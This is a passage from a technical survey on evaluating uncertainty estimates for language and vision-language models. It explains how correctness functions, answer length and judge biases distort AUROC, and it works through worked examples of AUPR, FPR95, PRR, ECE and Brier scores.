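The derivation assumed that marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Answer length often breaks this assumption. Suppose the reference is "blue" and an answer of L words contains that word. Its ROUGE-L F1 is 2/(L + 1), so with a threshold of 0.5 any answer longer than three words is marked wrong. "The car in the picture is blue" scores 0.25.

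Suppose an uncertainty score is based on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every word is one token with a probability of 0.9, a three-word answer has a probability of 0.73 and a seven-word answer 0.48. The longer answer gets the higher uncertainty score and is also marked wrong, although it is right. This marking error makes the uncertainty score look better at predicting wrong answers. If all the answers contained "blue", a baseline that used only answer length would have an AUROC of 1.

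Santilli and colleagues proved that the measured AUROC is too high if the function that labels answers as correct or incorrect tends to mark wrong answers with low uncertainty scores as correct and right answers with high scores as incorrect. It is too low if the function tends to do the opposite. The distortion differs in size between methods, so it can change their ranking, and more data does not remove it.

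They then tested this on text-only question answering, with 7 correctness functions, 4 datasets, 4 models and 8 uncertainty methods. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Changing only the correctness function changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a language model marked them. Sequence probability, perplexity (which averages over tokens) and trained probes changed rank the most. Probes can also share a correctness function's bias through training, since they may learn the mistakes of the function that labelled their data.

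Four people marked each of 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, to find out which functions to trust. The two judges that agreed with them most were Qwen2.5-72B with a prompt and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in order, came next. Recall does not penalize length, but a model could exploit this by listing several answers. The annotators had instructions to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so their agreement with a judge does not show whether the references are true.

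*The Illusion of Progress*, also text-only, shows how large the effect can be. With the model Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 when answers were marked with ROUGE-L and 0.584 when they were marked with GPT-4o-mini. The abstract reports a drop of up to 45.9%, but this is the difference divided by the lower value; dividing by the higher one gives 31%. Other results showed little or no inflation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same comparison gave 0.709 and 0.700, and on trivia questions the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 under the judge. The researchers also repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers without changing their content. After four repetitions, the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L on the search questions had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

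A score that correlates with length may still reflect a real difference between right and wrong answers. In the same study, the answers that the judge marked wrong tended to be longer, and length alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral when the prompt included five solved examples. One check is to report a length-only baseline next to the other methods, as Wang and colleagues do on VizWiz. Another is to compare only answers of similar length. *U-Space* (2026), a study of language models, does this by adding length-controlled versions of its metrics.

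Using a judge removes most of the length problem but can introduce other shared biases. If a judge marks "unknown" as wrong, every verbal abstention automatically counts as a correct prediction of error. Santilli and colleagues warn that a judge's errors may also correlate with a score that uses the same language model. Semantic entropy, for example, needs a model to compare meanings, and an evaluator should not also use that model as the judge.

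### Picking a function, or averaging over several

With so many defensible correctness functions, researchers can choose one that favors their method, even unintentionally. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this choice could improve a method's ranking on text-only datasets. They counted how often each method ranked among the top three, first using an average over several judges and then using the correctness function most favorable to that method. Thirteen of the 14 methods ranked in the top three more often with their most favorable function. The share rose from 13% to 50% for a score based on the least likely token, from 13% to 44% for perplexity, and from 31% to 56% for answer length.

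Their remedy is to use several judges. Each judge marks all the answers, and the evaluator computes one AUROC per judge and averages them. The judges should differ in model family and prompt, and may also differ in temperature. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.08. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The marking for all their experiments cost around $40.

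The halving follows from how the researchers sampled judges. They drew them at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool, and the standard deviation of an average of four such draws is always half that of one. Real judges may share errors, in which case adding a fourth helps less. The standard deviation also measures only how far judges differ from each other, and they could all differ from people in the same way.

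Even so, 0.08 is large compared with the gaps that studies report. In the Seifi study, the three best methods on ScienceQA and MMMU without answer options were only 0.02 apart. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all three methods were scored against the same marks, and a judge that lowers one method's AUROC will often lower the others too.

The prompt given to a judge model needs as much care as the choice of model. Ielanskyi and colleagues used one prompt that asks whether the answer means the same as the expected one, and another that presents the references as examples and asks whether the answer is correct. On a task where many different texts satisfy the instructions, the two prompts gave very different results, and only the largest judges with the second prompt ranked the uncertainty methods at all similarly to an exact check. Many questions about images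 also have several correct answers. For example, the references for "What are the sticks for?", asked about a photo in the study by Mañas and colleagues, include "balance" and "pushing", which are both correct but differ in meaning.

### Label sets and free text

*Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models* (Zhu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) is the most direct test of correctness functions for VLMs. Three models predicted diagnoses or outcomes from health records, choosing among four to six labels. Only one of the three tasks, predicting what happens to an emergency patient, had images (electrocardiograms) in its input.

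Two annotators marked 450 predictions, 50 for each pairing of task and model, and agreed on 445 before discussing the rest. Three of the eight functions tested came closest to the human marks. One of them, BEM, is a small model trained to recognize equivalent answers.

| Correctness function | Right answers rejected (of 229) | Wrong answers accepted (of 221) | Average error in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
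| Exact match | 4 | 0 | 0.005 |
| BEM | 0 | 9 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-4 31B as judge | 0 | 16 | 0.021 |

All 16 of the judge's mistakes were among the 30 answers that the annotators classed as invalid or uncertain. The judge first translated each answer into labels without seeing the reference, and a fixed rule then compared the labels. A hedged answer could presumably become a definite label in that translation. Such errors are a problem in a test of uncertainty because a good uncertainty score should be high for a hedged answer, and the judge's mistaken mark then counts against that score.

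Zhu and colleagues also applied the three functions to 23,254 predictions, most of which had no human marks. Changing the function shifted AUROC by up to 0.146 and reversed some rankings. For predicting conditions in intensive care, the LogTokU score beat the Self-Certainty score with the judge (AUROC 0.586 against 0.525) but lost to it with BEM (0.440 against 0.512).

These main numbers come from a task without images. On the emergency task, the largest shift was 0.033. The biggest changes also came from using BEM. The judge and exact match never differed by more than 0.023, and the same method ranked best under both on all three tasks. The study still shows that good agreement with people on single answers does not guarantee a stable AUROC, since BEM had matched the annotators slightly better than the judge had.

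Zhu and colleagues found exact match most reliable, whereas Santilli and colleagues recommend judges. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of answers. A model that must name labels from a short list either names the right ones or does not, so exact match seldom errs. It rejected 4 right answers that the judge accepted, but it avoided all 16 of the judge's mistakes. A model that writes a full sentence will almost never reproduce a short reference word for word, so exact match would reject nearly every answer.

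VQA falls between these cases, and the results of Mañas and colleagues vary accordingly. For a BLIP model fine-tuned on a VQA dataset and tested on VQAv2, VQA accuracy correlated with human judgement about as well as GPT-3.5 did (0.85 and 0.84). They attribute this to the model's many wrong answers, which a strict rule identifies well. For BLIP-2, which had no such fine-tuning, on a dataset with a single reference per question, the correlations were 0.41 for VQA accuracy and 0.60 for GPT-3.5. Crowd workers also found these answers hard to mark. Their agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, which Mañas and colleagues attribute to noise in the datasets and to ambiguous questions and answers.

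For multiple-choice questions and fixed labels, exact match is the better choice, provided the evaluator checks that the program extracts the chosen option correctly. Free-form answers need several judges and, as Santilli and colleagues advise, a comparison with human marks on each new kind of data. On an easy dataset, human markers should spend most of their effort on the answers marked wrong, because wrongly rejected answers distort the results most there. If the marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the evaluator can put the observed x and y into the general formula and solve it for the true AUROC. In the earlier example, this would turn 0.65 back into 0.80. If the errors cluster at high or low scores, this correction fails, and the evaluator needs to fix the marks before comparing methods.

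## Measuring whether a score ranks wrong answers above right ones

The usual metric for ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every cutoff on the uncertainty score, the curve plots the share of wrong answers above the cutoff against the share of right answers above it. The area equals the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so an evaluator can compute it by counting the pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher.

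### Counting pairs

The invented example of ten answers has four wrong answers and six right ones, which makes 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A pair is ordered correctly if the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score.

| Wrong answer | Uncertainty score | Right answers with a lower score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
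| 8 | 0.35 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 6 |

In total, 17 of 24 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.71. A random score would get about 0.5, and a perfect score would get 1. Real results are often similar to this example. The methods Seifi and colleagues tested averaged between 0.59 and 0.74.

Only the order counts, so squaring the ten scores or taking their logarithms still gives 17 pairs. The same property can be used to check published tables. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several signals into one confidence score for language models. One signal is 1/(1 + NLL), with NLL averaged over the tokens. It falls whenever perplexity rises, so the two should have the same AUROC on the same answers. Averaging the published AUROCs over six datasets gives 0.629 for both with Qwen2-1.5B, but 0.582 for the signal and 0.595 for perplexity with Mistral-7B.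 The choice of score can't explain this gap, so something else presumably differed between the two experiments.

AUROC doesn't measure calibration, and it also doesn't show how many of the most confident answers are wrong. Suppose two methods each rank ten answers from most to least confident. The first ranks four right answers at the top, then three wrong, one right, one wrong and one right. The second ranks a wrong answer at the top, then five right, one wrong, one right and two wrong. Both put 17 of the 24 pairs of right and wrong answers in the correct order, so they have the same AUROC. But a system that answered only the four most confident questions would make no errors with the first method and one with the second.

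### Precision-recall area and false-positive rate

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) gives more weight to one end of the list. To compute it for wrong answers, the evaluator goes down the list from the most uncertain answer and calculates precision at each wrong one. Precision is the share of wrong answers among those covered so far, including the current one. In the example, the precision values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/8, and the AUPR is their average, 0.69. A random order would get about 0.40, the error rate.

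AUPR is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on the error rate. Suppose the dataset were easier, so that each right answer in the example occurred ten times with the same score.

| | 4 wrong, 6 right | 4 wrong, 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPR for wrong answers (chance level) | 0.69 (0.40) | 0.35 (0.06) |
| AUPR for right answers (chance level) | 0.82 (0.60) | 0.98 (0.94) |

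The score separates right from wrong exactly as well as before, yet one version of AUPR halves and the other rises almost to 1. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports a real case with image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, single networks had an error rate of 8.0% and an AUPR of 0.482 for detecting their errors, while an ensemble of networks had an error rate of 6.2% and an AUPR of 0.439. The ensemble had the higher prediction rejection ratio (0.868 against 0.846), a metric that does not depend on the error rate in this way, although its lower AUPR makes it seem worse at detecting its errors.

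*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) prefers AUPR to AUROC on imbalanced datasets. This is reasonable for comparing several scores on the same answers, because they all have the same chance level, but risky for comparing datasets or models, where the chance level can differ.

A reported AUPR means little unless the paper states which answers count as "positive", meaning the ones the score is used to find. Seifi and colleagues treat wrong answers as positive, whereas Miao and colleagues treat right answers as positive. The choice greatly affects AUPR but doesn't affect AUROC, provided the evaluator also reverses the score. On a reading comprehension dataset where Qwen2.5-14B was right about 95% of the time, Miao and colleagues report an AUPR of 0.93 for P(true), slightly below the 0.95 or so that a random order would have reached. The AUROC was only 0.40.

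The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) also depends on the positive class. Miao and colleagues define it as the share of wrong answers that a system accepts when its cutoff is just loose enough to accept 95% of the right ones, so lower is better. In the ten-answer example, the system has to accept all six right answers and also accepts three of the four wrong ones, so FPR95 is 0.75. If wrong answers are the positive class, the system has to flag all four of them and also flags four of the six right ones, so FPR95 is 0.67.

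Because FPR95 uses a single point on the curve, a few answers can change a comparison. Miao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. CoE-C, a score based on how hidden states change from layer to layer, had a better AUROC than perplexity (0.641 against 0.619) but a worse FPR95 (0.901 against 0.888). The published rates are all consistent with a total of 242 wrong answers, so the difference in FPR95 is three answers.

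### Prediction rejection ratio

To compute the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), an evaluator plots how many errors would remain as a person corrected the model's answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain. A random score gives a straight line on average, and a perfect score brings the errors down to zero as fast as possible. PRR is the area between the random line and the actual curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve. For example, if the areas under the random, actual and perfect curves are 20, 15 and 8, PRR is (20 − 15)/(20 − 8) = 5/12, or about 0.42.

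This is the same as 2 × 0.708 − 1. The match is no coincidence. With w wrong answers, r right ones and an AUROC of A, each pair in the wrong order delays the correction of an error by one step. The area under the actual curve is therefore

w²/2 + (1 − A)wr.

Setting A to 1 gives the perfect curve and setting it to 0.5 gives the random one. It follows that

PRR = (A − 0.5)wr / 0.5wr = 2A − 1.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* warns that AUROC overstates performance when errors are rare, and offers PRR as an alternative to AUPR. For answers marked right or wrong, however, this PRR is AUROC on a different scale.

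Other papers define PRR differently. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for testing uncertainty scores, removes the most uncertain answers without correcting them and tracks the average quality of those that remain. Applied step by step to the ten answers, this gives 0.52. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of language-model agents, stops after rejecting half the answers, because rejecting too many can inflate the quality of the rest. That gives 0.37. The same ranking has a PRR of 0.37, 0.42 or 0.52, depending on the definition.

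### Ties and missing scores

Ties, such as the 80.7% of parseable stated confidences at the maximum in the Seifi study, pull AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a share t of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones have the maximum confidence, and A is the AUROC among the remaining answers. Pairs in which neither answer has the maximum make up (1 − t)² of the total and contribute A. If both answers have it, the tie counts half. If only one has it, that is the wrong answer half the time, so these pairs also average half. Altogether,

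AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − t)²(A − 0.5).

With t = 0.807, even a perfect ranking of the remaining answers gives an AUROC of only 0.52, but stated confidence averaged 0.60 in the study. So either right answers received the maximum confidence more often than wrong ones, or the replies that could not be parsed were wrong unusually often. For instance, if 87% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones received the maximum, AUROC would be between 0.56 and 0.60, depending on the ranking of the rest.

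The AUROC formulas in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) and *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) give no credit for ties, counting a pair only if the wrong answer's score is strictly higher. Applied as written, they give a constant score an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5. Standard software counts each tie as half, so the reported results may still be right.

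Seifi and colleagues could not parse 9.6% of replies. They assigned these replies the maximum uncertainty and still judged the answers. If parsing failures are unrelated to correctness, the formula above applies, with t as the failure rate. An AUROC of 0.70 would fall to 0.66 at a failure rate of 9.6%, and to 0.61 at InternVL2-2B's rate of 25.9%.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) instead drops such replies, which made up 4 to 11% of the replies for each combination of model and dataset. This avoids inventing a score, but different methods may then be tested on different answers. The problem is larger in *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), which compares Qwen2-VL-2B at full precision with a 4-bit version. The full-precision version stated a confidence in 99% of replies and the 4-bit version in 64%. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56 at full precision and 0.61 at 4 bits, so compression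 seems to help slightly. Under Seifi and colleagues' rule, the 0.61 would drop to about 0.55 if the failures were unrelated to correctness. It is safest to publish the parse rate, give results under both rules, and compare methods on the answers for which all of them have a score.

Ferdous found that the models often replied with just the name of a dish, such as "Beignets", and no confidence, and counted these replies as right if the name matched the correct answer. Marking them wrong would have made the test partly about predicting formatting mistakes.

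Refusals create a different kind of tie. Verbal abstention has only two values, so its AUROC is

0.5 + (h − g)/2,

where h is the share of wrong answers on which the model abstains and g the share of right ones. On MM-Vet with long answers, the models abstained on 3.3% of questions and were right on 54.6%. Even if every abstention fell on a wrong answer, AUROC would be only about 0.54. Seifi and colleagues report 0.53 and describe it as chance level. A better reading is that the models seldom abstained, since the few abstentions were nearly all on answers marked wrong.

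Refusals can also distort other scores. A reply like "I cannot tell from the image" may have high token probabilities, and if the judge marks it wrong, it counts as a confident error. Reporting AUROC with and without refusals shows how much they affect it.

### Too few errors, reversed scores and partial credit

AUROC is undefined if a model makes no errors, and nearly meaningless if it makes only one. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* tested about 100 food photos per condition. In slightly dim light, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 99% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.39. With a single wrong answer, that AUROC depends only on where the wrong answer ranks among the right ones. The AUROC of 0.96 for token probability in the same condition is just as unreliable, and a confidence interval computed by resampling these answers cannot show how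 a second error would have changed either value.

When there are enough errors, an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. On mathematics questions, Miao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.30 for P(true) with Qwen2.5-14B. Reversing the score would give 0.70, better than all but one of the other eleven baselines. But reversing a score after seeing the test results uses those results to design the method, so evaluators have to fix the direction beforehand or choose it on separate data.

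A low value can also come from a programming error. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) checked for this by running its evaluation code on a random score, a perfect score built from the marks, and a score that only recorded whether parsing had failed. The perfect score reached the upper bound and the other two stayed near 0.5, so the code had the direction of the score right and parsing failures were little help in predicting errors. Some methods were still below 0.5 in one setting. Several of these also had lower average uncertainty on wrong answers than on right ones, which suggests that the reversal was real.

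When answers can earn partial credit, AUROC also depends on the cutoff between right and wrong. Santilli and colleagues list cutoffs from earlier papers that range from 0.1 to 1.0 for ROUGE-L alone. Suppose three answers have credits of 1, 0.6 and 0 and uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the last answer counts as wrong, and AUROC is 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.8, the last two count as wrong, and AUROC is 1.

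*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a study of automatic grading, avoids the cutoff by using the C-index. The C-index is the share of pairs in which the answer with the larger error has the higher uncertainty score. It is 2/3 in the example because only the pair with credits of 0.6 and 0 is in the wrong order. The version of PRR in *LM-Polygraph* also accepts partial credit, since it averages answer quality.

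### Why two models' values are not on one scale

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, concluded that neither AUROC nor AUPR for detecting errors can be compared directly between image classifiers. Each model gets different images wrong, so separating its wrong answers from its right ones is a different task for each model. A higher AUROC for one model therefore does not necessarily mean that the score works better for that model.

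The same applies to VLMs. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. For 30 of these, the photo is blurred and the uncertainty score is higher than for any right answer. The other ten errors come from a common misconception, and their scores look just like those of right answers. AUROC is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

A stronger model can read the blurred photos but shares the misconception, so it makes only the ten remaining errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. The score is no worse at detecting those errors than before, but the stronger model no longer makes the errors that were easy to detect.

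The effect can also favor the stronger model. On the medical questions that Fazla and colleagues used, the NLL of the option token had an AUROC of 0.720 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was right 47.0% of the time, and 0.578 for MedGemma-4B, which was right 37.2% of the time. Lucky guesses make up a larger share of a weaker model's right answers, which lowers the highest AUROC we can expect. With four options per question and blind guessing, that limit would be 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.72 for MedGemma-4B, so guessing could account for much of the gap.

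*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* presents PRR as suitable for comparing models with different error rates. This is true only in the narrow sense that PRR does not depend on the number of errors, since it still depends on which errors a model makes.

This also weakens Seifi and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of method matters more than the choice of model. They base it on AUROC, which varied from 0.59 to 0.74 between methods and from 0.67 to 0.75 between models. The range between methods is good evidence because it comes from the same models and questions. The range between models depends on both how well the scores work and how detectable each model's errors are, and these effects may partly cancel out.

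Comparing scores within one model is fair, as Ashukha and colleagues accept, because every score ranks the same right and wrong answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, Ferdous found an AUROC of 0.98 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence, a difference that can't be due to a change in the model's errors.

The comparison is fair only if the method doesn't change the model's answers, and a prompt that asks for answer and confidence together may change them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* avoids this by showing the model its finished answer and asking for the confidence separately, which requires a second run.

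## Measuring calibration and prediction sets

A user who sees "90%" next to an answer needs about 90% of such answers to be correct. Calibration metrics test this, which AUROC cannot do. Calibration metrics require confidences between 0 and 1 that are meant as probabilities, and only some methods produce these.

### Calibration on the ten answers

The simplest measure is the signed calibration gap, mean confidence minus accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses it because its sign shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The ten answers have a mean confidence of 0.788 and an accuracy of 0.60, so the gap is +0.188 and the model is overconfident. However, opposite errors cancel, so a model that is overconfident by 20 points on half its answers and underconfident by 20 points on the other half has a gap of zero.

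A reliability diagram keeps such errors apart. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, where each bin counts in proportion to its share of the answers:

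ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

Suppose the evaluator splits the ten answers into two groups at 0.8. The upper six have a mean confidence of 0.897 and an accuracy of 0.667, and the lower four have 0.625 and 0.50. ECE is then 0.6 × 0.230 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.19. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, the answers fall into five of them:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
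|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.950 | 0.667 | +0.283 | 0.085 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.843 | 0.667 | +0.177 | 0.053 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 7 | 0.750 | 1.000 | −0.250 | 0.025 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8, 9 | 0.625 | 0.500 | +0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.000 | +0.500 | 0.050 |

The total is 0.24, although the answers and confidences are the same as before. Answer 7 now has a bin to itself, so its gap no longer offsets the overconfidence of its neighbours. If every answer had its own bin, ECE would be 0.39.

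Chance also raises ECE. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the accuracy in a bin of m answers differs from the true rate a by about √(2a(1 − a)/(πm)) on average. At a true rate of 60%, the average gap is 0.04 with 100 answers per bin and 0.10 with 15. If the 60 questions of LLaVA-Bench were split into ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model with a 60% chance of being right on each question would have an expected ECE of about 0.17. Two ECE values are therefore hard to compare unless the binning and the number of answers are similar.

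The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the ten answers it is 0.242, and more than a third of that comes from answer 3, which was wrong at a confidence of 0.92.

### Why a constant can look calibrated

Now suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.60 to every answer. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.240, both better than with the original confidences, even though identical confidences cannot rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

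The constant has a better Brier score only because the original confidences are too high. Subtracting 0.188 from each of them keeps their order and lowers their Brier score to 0.207, clearly better than the constant. Unlike ECE, the Brier score takes ranking into account, but it also depends on accuracy. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A Brier score of 0.12 would therefore be good at 60% accuracy but worse than the constant at 90%, so it helps to report the constant's score alongside the model's.

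Results close to those of a constant confidence occur in practice. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 92% of the questions correctly on CLEVR, a dataset of rendered geometric objects. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.025 but an AUROC of only 0.52. Their training raised the AUROC to 0.80 but also raised the ECE to 0.035, so judged by ECE alone, the training made the confidences on this dataset slightly worse.

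A constant confidence score can also be poorly calibrated. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computed confidence from token probabilities for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 VQAv2 questions. Mean confidence was 0.999, while accuracy was 55.6%. Every answer fell into the top bin, so the ECE of 0.443 is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The paper suggests that short answers partly explain the high confidence, since the probability of their main token is often close to 1 regardless of calibration.

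Even an ECE based on varied confidences can hide large calibration errors in part of a dataset. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B made 13,077 yes/no judgements about a dialogue task with maps. With both maps in view, its ECE was 0.174 overall, 0.094 where the right answer was "yes" and 0.403 where it was "no". The model leaned towards "yes", so its high confidence matched its accuracy more closely when "yes" was correct. For any dataset where one answer dominates, ECE is worth reporting separately for each correct answer.

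### Turning scores into probabilities

Token entropy and semantic entropy are not probabilities, so their ECE depends heavily on how the evaluator converts them to confidences. Min-max scaling sets the lowest uncertainty in the test set to a confidence of 1 and the highest to 0. For example, if the entropies in the test set run from 0 to 2.30, an answer with a semantic entropy of 0.80 gets a confidence of 0.65, but if the highest entropy is 1.00, the same answer gets 0.20. A single unusual question can therefore change the confidence of other answers and the ECE.

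A better option is to learn the conversion from answers whose correctness is known. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in

confidence = σ(a × score + b),

with σ as in the formula for probes. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that may never fall as the score rises. If higher scores mean higher confidence, neither method reverses the order of two answers. Platt scaling leaves AUROC exactly as it was, and isotonic regression changes it slightly because it can create ties.

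Seifi and colleagues fitted a map of this kind for each pair of model and method. They sorted the scores of a small mixed sample from all their datasets into eight equal-sized groups, took each group's error rate, and used isotonic regression to keep the rates in order. They applied each map to every dataset. Without the maps, ECE was 0.25 for P(true) and 0.29 for stated confidence. The table gives some of the results with the maps, alongside those for a constant equal to the error rate in the fitting sample.

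| Method | ECE, short answers | ECE, full sentences | ECE, long answers | ECE, all | Brier score, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 0.111 | 0.154 | 0.081 | 0.109 | 0.192 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.117 | 0.146 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.211 |
| P(true) | 0.160 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.131 | 0.213 |
| Stated confidence | 0.136 | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.114 | 0.215 |
| Constant | 0.147 | 0.101 | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.233 |

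All eleven methods tested this way had an overall ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than the constant. On long answers, the constant had a lower ECE than all of them. This is probably because accuracy varies so much between the datasets. If the constant implies an accuracy of about 60%, it is off by 25 points on ScienceQA and 14 on MMMU, but by only 3 to 5 points on the two datasets with long answers. ECE here mostly measures how far each dataset's accuracy is from the average. The Brier score does separate the methods, and all of them beat the constant on it.

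### What studies of VLMs have found

Accuracy also explains much of the variation in stated confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked ten VLMs to reason step by step and state their confidence, then computed ECE with ten bins. The questions covered college subjects, videos, visual facts and mathematics. A model that always claimed certainty would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so the table shows ECE beside error rate.

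| Model | MMMU-Pro: error rate | MMMU-Pro: ECE | MathVision: error rate | MathVision: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.263 | 0.047 | 0.440 | 0.111 |
| o1 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.350 | 0.321 | 0.570 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.462 | 0.392 | 0.592 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.613 | 0.496 | 0.751 | 0.660 |

Every model here except OpenAI's o3 did only a little better than it would have by always reporting complete certainty. GPT-4.1 appears much better calibrated than Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly because it is more accurate. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reports that less accurate models tend to have larger gaps between confidence and accuracy, even when their confidence patterns look alike. For this reason, the paper relies mainly on calibration plots instead of ECE.

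The result for o3 is harder to attribute to accuracy, because o1 was almost as accurate but had five times the ECE on MMMU-Pro. Xuan and colleagues credit the ability to reason with images, which o3 shares with o4-mini. That is plausible, but both models come from one company and differ from the others in many ways. On MMMU-Pro, o4-mini also had an ECE of 0.174, which is closer to o1's than to o3's.

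On MathVista, another mathematics dataset, o3's ECE was 0.242, but this value may be unreliable. All ten models scored between 42.6% and 50.0% on MathVista, though their accuracy on MathVision ranged from 24.9% to 56.0%, and Xiao and colleagues measured 67.9% on MathVista for the small Qwen3-VL-4B. Something other than ability may have limited the scores, such as a judge marking correct answers wrong. Such errors directly affect measured calibration, because wrongly rejecting 10% of all answers raises the signed gap by 0.10.

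*VMMU* (2025), a test built on Vietnamese exam questions with images, also found o3 best calibrated, with an ECE of 17.7%, compared with 28.5% to 48.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. ECE does not indicate whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so o3, with a mean confidence of 56.7%, could have had any accuracy from 39% to 74%.

Xuan and colleagues also gave models each problem once as an image and once as text. On mathematical functions, the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 0.353 when the function was shown as a plot and 0.008 when it was written as a formula. The models were also much less accurate on the plots, so this comparison again doesn't separate calibration from accuracy.

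For more recent commercial models, public figures exist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, some with images. Scale Labs derives a calibration error from the models' stated confidence. It uses the root mean square of the gaps, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026:

| Model | Error rate | Calibration error |
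|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 68% | 49% |

The three calibration errors are almost the same, but Gemini's is close to what it would be if the model always reported complete certainty, while the other two models' errors are well below their equivalent levels. All three may be somewhat too high because, according to the same entry, an outside investigation suggested that around 30% of the reference answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

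#### Correcting overconfidence afterwards

The clearest evidence on fitted maps comes from *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three radiology datasets. When they measured confidence from 20 sampled answers, every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Most changes to the prompt, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, did little to help.

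Platt scaling worked far better. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as those with yes/no answers, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. It did not change AUROC, which stayed at 0.522 for InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on closed questions. The model's confidence now roughly matched its accuracy on average but still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. To improve the ranking, the researchers had to add a second signal that estimates whether the image supports the answer, which raised AUROC by 7.3 points on open questions.

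Byun and colleagues also computed calibration error using bins holding equal numbers of answers, and it was about 0.10 after Platt scaling on both kinds of question. A fitted map can move most confidences into one or two equal-width bins, where errors average out. Bins with equal numbers of answers split them into smaller groups, which exposes more of the errors but adds noise. With 15 answers per bin, chance alone would produce an error of 0.10, and cross-validation leaves fairly small test sets.

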